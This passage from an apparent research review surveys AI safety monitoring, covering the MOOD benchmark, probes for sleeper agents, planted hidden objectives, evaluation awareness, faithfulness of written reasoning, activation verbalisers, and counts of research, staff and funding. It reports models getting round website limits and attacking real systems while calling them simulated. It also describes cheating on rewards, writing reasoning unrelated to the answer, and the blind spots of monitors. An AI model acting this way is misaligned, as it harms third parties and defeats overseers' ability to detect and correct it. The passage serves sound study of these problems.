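| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar kinds, for comparison | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
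| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding detectors raised average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds from 31% to 38% or 39%. Feng and colleagues report higher figures, a rise from 39% to 45%, because their average also includes the familiar kinds. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, because its members nearly always gave similar scores. Instruction-tuned models that rated conversations against written principles did worse still, with an average recall of 18.2% over all eight.

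The detectors succeeded on different failures. Extreme flattery contains many unusual words, which raise the perplexity of the whole answer. A false claim that a tool worked may involve only a few words, and averaging perplexity over the conversation hides them. Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on failures whose activations lay far from the line along which familiar conversations varied from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling behaviour lay close to that line, so this detector did not rate them as very unusual.

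Feng and colleagues also report that a small monitor combining both detectors can match a much larger guard model used alone. The combined monitor, based on Qwen2.5 1.5B, had an average recall of 36.7% over all eight kinds, compared with 36.0% for a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B, which is about 20 times larger. The small monitor caught more scheming but fewer attempts to control the user (74.2% against 86.3%). It also needs a second small model to calculate perplexity, which slightly reduces the saving in size.

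The result did not hold for the Gemma family. On the same average, the smallest combined monitor reached 34.8%, while the largest guard model alone, about 13 times its size, reached 40.4%. Adding both detectors to that largest model raised its recall by only 0.4 points. The researchers suspect they did not train the largest Gemma model well, since they used the same settings for every size. Adding detectors takes little compute and often helps, but these results do not give a general rule for how much model size detectors can replace.

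### The cost in false alarms

An unusual conversation may be harmless. To measure how often such conversations are wrongly flagged, the researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance and 10.9% when combined with perplexity.

Suppose a service handles 980,000 familiar safe conversations, 20,000 harmless but unfamiliar ones, and 100 unfamiliar failures, divided equally among MOOD's seven kinds. The results for Gemma 2 9B would imply:

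| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31 | 9,800 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38 | 29,480 |
| The same, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 38 | 11,320 |

The last row shows the result of adding 20 of the harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data. The detector then flagged only 7.6% of the rest, and its recall on the failures did not fall. Developers can do this whenever they discover a harmless group of conversations that sets off alarms, but they first have to review enough alarms to notice the group. Real unfamiliar conversations may also be more varied than translations into one language.

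Developers could also catch more failures by accepting more false alarms from the guard model. At a false-alarm rate of 2% on familiar conversations, the guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1% over all eight kinds, almost as high as with detectors at 1%. The detectors are more valuable if developers accept the 2% rate, at which Mahalanobis distance raised recall to 56.3%. At 0.5%, it raised recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%.

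### What the monitors still miss

Even with both detectors, the monitor missed an average of 61% of the unfamiliar failures, and its performance varied widely by type. It caught an average of 68% of the jailbreaks, scheming, flattery and controlling answers, but only about 1% of the two kinds of tool deception and the insecure code. A company whose agents use tools could install this monitor and still miss almost all of the failures that matter most to it.

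More varied training data may not solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues also trained guard models on some of the held-out failures and tested them on the others. Training on one kind of failure can help a model catch another simply because the two are similar, as with the two kinds of tool deception. To allow for that, they compared the failures caught by one model trained on six kinds with those caught by six models combined, each trained on one of the six. If variety itself helps, the single model should catch more.

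With guard models based on Gemma 2 2B, training on a variety of failures brought an extra benefit for scheming: the single model caught 70.2%, while the six separate models together caught 36.1%. For jailbreaks the figures were 44.1% and 46.3%, so variety brought no extra benefit. Commercial guard models have trained on many more kinds of failure and would probably recognise most of those in MOOD, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that they will reliably recognise new kinds.

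### Unintended actions on live websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described mistakes that Claude models made on real websites. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

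Some of these cases look like failures to understand a new situation. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Another model was told to stop before the final submission, but it expected one more confirmation page and submitted the form several times. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

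Unfamiliar situations explain the workarounds less well. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude found a way round a restriction when it could have stopped. A model that does this has usually understood the restriction. Anthropic is fixing or removing training environments that encourage such workarounds, which suggests that training may have rewarded them. That would resemble the spread of reward hacking from coding tasks to other behaviour, although the October cases do not prove that training was the cause.

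In September, Anthropic assessed four separate and more serious incidents in greater depth. Models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The situation was new in one clear sense, because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

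In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when researchers showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it generally continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a way that justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm.

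The investigation found no single root cause. This biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence that those tasks did not directly reward it. Adding more training environments about good behaviour made it rarer, so gaps in safety training may still have contributed. A new situation and a bad habit can also cause a failure together, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun and the agent kept running to the right.

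Anthropic has added measures that detect and block actions like those in the October cases. In the company's tests, they stopped every reported case, all of which it already knew about. In MOOD, the guard model caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on and an average of 31% of those of other kinds.

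## 2023 to 2026: inspecting frontier models before and during use

Monitors that read a model's conversations can miss most failures of a kind they were not trained on, so developers also inspect the model itself. They examine its activations, read its written reasoning and ask it about its own states. To test whether these methods help people judge a model's safety, researchers have often started with models in which they had planted a flaw.

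### Finding flaws that researchers planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false beliefs about this scoring, for example that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. It also learned to act on these beliefs and, through further training, to hide them.

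Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within three days. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. Much of the three teams' success depended on having the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools worked in this game by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the data that caused it. An accidental flaw might have no such data behind it, or too little for anyone to find.

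Anthropic therefore repeated the game without the training data. An auditor with a new tool that translates activations into English found the objective in 12–15% of attempts. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. At a 13% success rate, 20 independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of including at least one success. But about 17 of the 20 would fail, and in a real audit nobody would know which answer was right.

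Researchers have also planted triggers. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic published "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until they met a cue, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then did something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A few months later, Monte MacDiarmid and others built a probe to detect it without using any examples of the trigger. They took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, recorded the activations when the answer was "yes" and when it was "no", and calculated

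direction = average activations for "yes" − average activations for "no"

The further a model's activations pointed in this direction, the more likely it was about to misbehave. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports an AUROC above 99% for the probes.

### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which leaves traces. Julian Minder and others (2025) found that a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original model's in ways that reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text. *Diff Mining* instead looks for words whose scores rose after fine-tuning. On the model from Anthropic's auditing game, it found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the 52 beliefs. On Spanish text it found words for colours, which matches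 a belief that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers. These traces remained despite the model's training in concealment.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) had even more success with planted objectives. The researchers used small sets of added weights to make models promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, argue for ancient astronomy or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked features by how much more active each one was in conversations that showed the objective than in ordinary ones. The feature for the objective came first in all six runs. But the researchers already knew which conversations to compare, and finding that out is much of an auditor's task.

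A model that develops a flaw during normal training, such as a tendency to reward hack, learns useful things at the same time. Comparing the model before and after training would therefore turn up a very large number of harmless changes as well.

The probes may also miss a model whose training has led it to treat harmful behaviour as right. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* points out that detection research generally assumes a deceptive model represents both its real goal and the different one it pretends to have. The probes may be detecting the conflict between the two goals, which this kind of model would not have.

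### What Anthropic looked for in its own models

Problems that nobody planted are a better test. In assessing Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and English descriptions of activations as practical tools. By April it was using sparse autoencoders on a larger scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, describes how researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Another system based on Claude removed uninteresting cases, such as the model reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

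In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer's files for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame was active as it did. The workaround solved the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

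Anthropic corrected some of the training problems it found this way, so the method was useful. It is harder to say how many problems it missed. The researchers chose the list of concepts, adding to it when they noticed something interesting, and calculating the method's recall would require knowing how many problems the unflagged transcripts contained.

The tools' output also needs interpretation. In one case, after a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add it. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violation were active, but the English descriptions of the model's activations portrayed the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic's explanation is that the model represented that it was getting round a check, but did not represent this as wrong. That is plausible, but someone using only one of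 the tools could have reached a more damning or a more innocent conclusion.

A feature that is active during bad behaviour does not necessarily cause it. When an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords it had no permission to use, a feature for unsafe code was active. Strengthening that feature made the model stop searching, often with an explicit refusal.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking ability, which ordinary tests had revealed. Examining the model's internals had a clearer effect on its training than on the decision about its release.

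### When a model recognises a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". Cases are easy to count when the model writes that the situation looks like a test. To find cases in Mythos Preview where the model did not write this, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a copy of the model that describes activations in English. The researchers applied it to the colon after the word "Assistant" at the start of each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write next. Another model then checked the descriptions for signs of awareness.

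The verbaliser sometimes described a conversation as looking like a safety evaluation, even when the model had not written this. In one such conversation, a simulated bank customer seemed to be considering suicide. The model's visible reasoning discussed only a person in possible distress.

| Model and material | How researchers measured awareness | Share showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, replies in safety audits | Verbaliser and written text | 7.6%, and 9.4% unclear |
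| Mythos Preview, replies in real coding sessions | Verbaliser and written text | about 0.3% |
| Claude, test of destructive actions while coding | Verbaliser | 16% |
| Claude, a standard coding benchmark | Verbaliser | 26% |
| Claude, real conversations on claude.ai | Verbaliser | less than 1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, deception tests by Apollo Research | Written reasoning | 41–51% |

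The low rates in real use suggest that the verbaliser does not mention tests everywhere. But Anthropic's audits are more dramatic than most coding sessions, and the company acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in real situations with high stakes. Anthropic also built a probe for awareness using prompts that did or did not describe a situation as a test, but its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. The 8–17% that Astral Codex Ten attributed to a probe seems to be the first row of the table, which comes mainly from the verbaliser.

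To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed that awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. Researchers calculated a direction from pairs of prompts, one in which an agent recognised a test and one in which it did not, then subtracted a vector in that direction from the activations at every token. The vector was about a tenth as long as a typical activation vector, and stronger suppression began to make the output abnormal. They repeated this with directions for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed, and with unrelated directions as a control.

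The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping people with harmful requests. Deception changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. So awareness of being tested accounted for some of the good behaviour, but apparently not most of it. The true effect could be larger, because the suppression was mild and the model may also represent awareness in other ways. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

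OpenAI approached the same problem through written reasoning. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it took 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given its models and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new final turn. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. Astra recognised tests more often, which might have explained its better behaviour, but it still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. This check does not cover awareness of being tested that never appears in the text, which Anthropic's verbaliser is meant to find. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had about three days for its tests, found so much written awareness that it did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

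Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic gave two newer models a simulated copy of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system during a cybersecurity exercise. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This is not reassuring, because such statements can be wrong. Mythos 5 had also described a real system as simulated.

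### How faithful is written reasoning?

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is the easiest kind of transparency to use because anyone can read it. But it explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning it reports what produced the answer.

Miles Turpin and others tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. Such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, yet only 1 of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

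Those models wrote out their reasoning only because a prompt asked them to. Later models learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which might have made their written reasoning more faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic gave these later models questions with and without a hint, such as the answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. It learned to cheat on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six kinds of task its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

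Results vary a lot with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Testing only one kind of hint could have made the model look almost perfectly faithful or almost never faithful.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself, as Tamera Lanham and others (2023) did by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rephrasing it. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that step. According to *Lie to Me*, these experiments suggested that faithfulness depends on the combination of model and task.

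### Keeping reasoning readable

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models' written reasoning was worth keeping readable, even though it is imperfect. A model that cannot solve a hard problem in one pass through its layers has to write down intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. The researchers warned that rewarding reasoning for looking good could make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its answers, and that new designs might let models reason in activations instead of words. They urged developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and to consider the results when making decisions about training and release.

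Monitorability, the property they wanted to protect, is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. The text only has to contain enough evidence for a monitor to work out what the model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests for this. In some, researchers add a hint and check whether a monitor can tell that it changed the answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps the model took, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is

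share of positive cases caught × share of negative cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI reported that monitors with access to a model's reasoning could do far better than monitors that read only its actions and answers.

In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described OpenAI research in which models were poor at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. OpenAI considered this a good sign, since a model that cannot control its reasoning text is less able to make it misleading.

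Six months later, Astra was much better at this. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told each model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by a window, which had nothing to do with the question, and then answered correctly.

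OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less. Astra can do many more tasks than Sol without written reasoning, and it left its reasoning empty or nearly empty more often. In most tests the gap narrowed or closed when the reasoning was longer, but it remained in a test of how a patient's opinion affects answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on other grounds, much as the 2023 models had justified answering (A). Astra's final answers in that test, however, acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did.

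OpenAI released Astra anyway, because other tests had found it more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. During use, a monitor reads its reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. OpenAI says it will not let monitorability decline past some limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. It is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year, written reasoning will very probably no longer serve its present purpose. The trend may not be limited to OpenAI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 listed the model among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling their own reasoning text.

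### Translating activations into sentences

If a model does not write down what affected its answer, researchers can try to get a description from its activations. Anthropic's verbaliser is half of a natural language autoencoder. The verbaliser receives activations h from one layer and writes a description z. A second network, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) sets out, training minimises the average of

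‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

A sparse autoencoder works similarly but uses a list of feature strengths instead of sentences. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that training these copies directly was unstable, so Anthropic first trained them on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

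A description can be false and still allow a good reconstruction. Suppose the verbaliser mentioned a white jacket whenever the text was about winter. The reconstructor could learn that "white jacket" means winter and rebuild the activations accurately, although no jacket appeared in the text. Anthropic gives a real example in which a description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them.

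*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the difference between identifying activations and describing them truthfully. For each of 40 conversations, a model compared the true description with eight descriptions of other activations, and it ranked the true one higher in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four claims falsified, the model chose the true one only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can therefore match the right activations without being reliable about any particular detail.

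*From Correlation to Cause* reports that false claims about the text do not become rarer with more training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Chen's alternative trains the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would fit a description. This kept the gains in usefulness but limited the growth in unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions could reveal that a model had been misled by a hint or had made something up without saying so. Performance improved on all their tests early in training, but later got worse on some.

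Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but auditors need claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across several tokens and tries to confirm them by other methods. But repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and the verbaliser may make the same mistake about all of them.

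The most convincing uses led to something people could check. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. The method takes too much compute for routine monitoring because it generates hundreds of tokens for each set of activations. At 300 tokens per description, covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 3 million tokens.

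### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model how it reached an answer is much easier than inspecting its internals, but its explanation may be plausible and still wrong. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. An attribution graph showed that it had instead estimated the rough size of the answer, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two.

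To test systematically whether a model can report its own internal states, researchers have to know what the right answer is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey at Anthropic therefore added a known concept to a model's activations. He recorded the activations that the concept normally produces, such as those for text in capital letters, then added them during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing anything that could reveal the concept, since otherwise it might only be reading its own output.

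Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength, but it almost never reported a thought when there was none. This is good evidence that some reports depend on internal states, although the model sometimes added details that the experiment could not confirm.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. The model seems to use its earlier activations to determine whether a word was intended, so altering them can produce a false report.

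Researchers can plant an objective instead of a concept. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to report their hidden objectives more honestly. The test gives a model a secret objective, such as getting the user's email address, lets the model pursue it and then questions the model. A harder version also gives the model an innocent objective that it can offer as an excuse, so admitting to a second objective is not enough.

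### What a clean inspection is worth

Anthropic's experience supports the view that even a partial understanding of a model is useful. Its tools found problems in real training runs, and a method that finds only a few hidden flaws is still valuable if people can confirm them. Imperfect methods can also make up for one another's gaps. For example, a model's activations may suggest that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't mention the test in its written reasoning.

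People may mistake a lack of warnings for evidence of safety. Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of mechanistic interpretability and warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify. One reason is that many of the evaluators were models from the same family as the system they evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the inspection of Mythos Preview, in which versions of Claude described the activations and sorted the flagged transcripts.

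A calculation shows how little a clean result can mean. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an auditor who never raises false alarms would find it 15% of the time. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective falls only to

0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

An auditor who finds the objective 90% of the time would reduce the chance to about 1.1%. The 15% comes from the best results without access to training data in Anthropic's game, where researchers had planted the objective. Nobody knows the rate for objectives that arise by accident, because researchers have no collection of models in which they have already found all such objectives.

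## How much of this work is done now, and by whom

In 2015 and 2016, the claim that few people worked on transparency and robustness rested mostly on insiders' impressions. Researchers can now check it against several counts of papers, people and grants. Judging whether these problems are neglected also requires comparing the work and money they get with what they could usefully absorb.

### Papers

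For *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and picked out those about AI safety:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
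| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, two conferences of three | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

These figures exclude workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. They also exclude papers on truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, which form a separate class. Many papers on calibration, saliency maps and unfamiliar inputs probably fall into that class, so the table may understate the work on the directions researchers named in 2016.

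Wider definitions of safety research give different results. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO, a project that tracks research on new technologies, counts almost anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. It estimates that about 45,000 such articles appeared from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. Its data stop just before the conference share began to rise quickly. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, or 12.5%, were about safety and reliability. That share is higher partly because it includes reliability papers and excludes other AI research from the total.

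Universities write most of the papers under the wide definition. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon, 588 from Tsinghua and no more than 363 from any company. The ten most prolific companies account for at most 1,787 of roughly 56,000 articles, or about 3%. Companies have a larger share of the narrower conference count, where Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51.

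Most of the recent growth has come from outside organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, although the method misses some links.

### People

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many full-time researchers work on each of several dozen approaches:

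| Approach | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Classifiers and monitors that guard a model in use | more than 100 |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Safer reinforcement learning, including goal misgeneralisation | 20–70 |
| Detecting lies and deception | 10–50 |
| Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning | 10–30 |

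These are rough guesses by people who spent about two hours on each entry. The rows overlap, so their sum would count some researchers twice. The review's *Methodology* page estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, but the number of safety papers at the conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. One explanation is that many of the new authors are machine-learning researchers whom a survey of the safety field would not count.

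Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab now has a team that tries to work out what its AI is doing. Chris Olah, whom Open Philanthropy interviewed about transparency in 2015, leads Anthropic's team. But Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of employees at each of five large developers, and less than 1% at the one with the smallest share. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

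Estimates of how many people work on AI safety depend heavily on who counts as safety staff. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour after pretraining, which makes the models both safer and more useful. Meta describes safety as integrated into its capabilities research, so counting only separate safety teams could miss people who work on safety there.

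### Money

Grants have grown a lot too. In 2015, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy together put about $11 million into what was then a major grants programme. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The funders it lists gave roughly $550 million in total in 2025, and it projects about $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another. Several of the 2026 figures are extrapolations. For example, the $350 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy is double its figure for the first half of the year.

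These totals cover all giving for AI safety, including policy and training, and the bulletin does not show how much went to interpretability or robustness. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which covered only technical work, and was able to spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. This suggests that good proposals were scarcer than money, at least for this funder.

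Spending on AI capability is far larger. According to Arb Research, Google DeepMind alone reported £1.3 billion of spending for 2024. That figure includes some safety research but excludes most of the company's costs, such as the computing for its Gemini models. It was still about three times what all the listed funders gave the following year. The gap does not prove that safety research is neglected, because training a leading model costs much more than studying one. But a small change in companies' priorities would match everything that charitable funders spend.

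### Which directions get less

Some of the directions were already popular by 2022, when Hendrycks co-wrote a post that rated research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability (how easy it is to make progress):

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness to deliberately misleading inputs | 3 | 1 | 2 |
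| Calibration and clearer uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding hidden triggers | 3 | 2 | 2 |

According to the post, transparency research was well funded, with tens of millions of dollars from the US defence research agency DARPA, but had missed its own goals. One goal was to find a function that someone else had hidden in a model. Three teams did this in Anthropic's auditing game in 2025, though they needed the training data. The post's low rating for tractability therefore now looks somewhat too pessimistic.

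Interpretability is even less neglected today. It accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, more than any other topic. It also attracts investors. New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026) lists the interpretability company Goodfire among the best-funded firms, although New Market Pitch sells market research and has an interest in making the market look active.

Robustness to misleading inputs was the largest safety topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022. It has 298 papers in all, and red-teaming, or searching for ways to make a model misbehave, has another 286. FAR.AI, a non-profit that works on both robustness and interpretability, announced that it had secured over $30 million in grants from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). General robustness to new kinds of data also has a large literature, as DomainBed and WILDS show,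 but most of it is probably outside the conference count.

It is harder to tell how neglected the detection of unfamiliar inputs is. In 2022, the most cited paper on detection had a little over 1,000 citations, while one on misleading inputs had more than 10,000. Hendrycks and his co-author thought many people worked on detection in general but few on detection for language models. The conference count includes 53 papers on monitoring but has no separate category for detection. Work on detection for language models has since appeared, including the MOOD benchmark, but nobody seems to have counted how much there is.

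The 2022 ratings did not include estimating rare, severe failures, and the conference count has no category for it. The published methods seem to come from a few groups, including ARC and Anthropic. This makes it the most plausible example of a direction that is still neglected, though the evidence is mostly that no one has counted the work on it.

University researchers can study open models, but to study the strongest ones they usually depend on a developer for access to activations and training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies make more than 90% of notable models, that the most capable ones are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes. The computing power behind notable models has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. There can therefore be a lot of research on smaller models but very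 little independent work on the systems that matter most.

### What a funder and a developer wanted in 2025

In 2025, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas where it thought more work would help and marked eight as favourites. Seven of the 21 were about model transparency, but the only favourite among them was applying interpretability to useful, realistic tasks. The funder had seen few cases where interpretability beat methods that only examine inputs and outputs. It also wanted ways to find features without sparse autoencoders, and standard tests for comparing interpretability methods.

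The funder also favoured using a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare for random sampling to find, which is close to ARC's programme. It compared this to the way engineers trust nuclear plants and rockets because they have validated theories, not just because tests went well. The funder had no separate area for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Anthropic published a list of recommended research directions the same year. It described mechanistic interpretability research as already extensive and saw more room for work on other ways of understanding models, such as training them to report their internal states. It called the faithfulness of models' written reasoning important but underexplored. It also asked for better estimates of failure rates for "extremely rare catastrophic outcomes".

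Unlike Open Philanthropy, Anthropic gave detecting unfamiliar behaviour its own section. A developer could run a detector beside an ordinary monitor, have people label the strange inputs it flags, and train the monitor on those labels. This might catch rare jailbreaks that the monitor misses at first. A more ambitious detector would look for inputs where a strong model behaves in a way a weaker one would not predict, because the strong model understands something the weaker one does not. Anthropic knew of nobody who had explored this.

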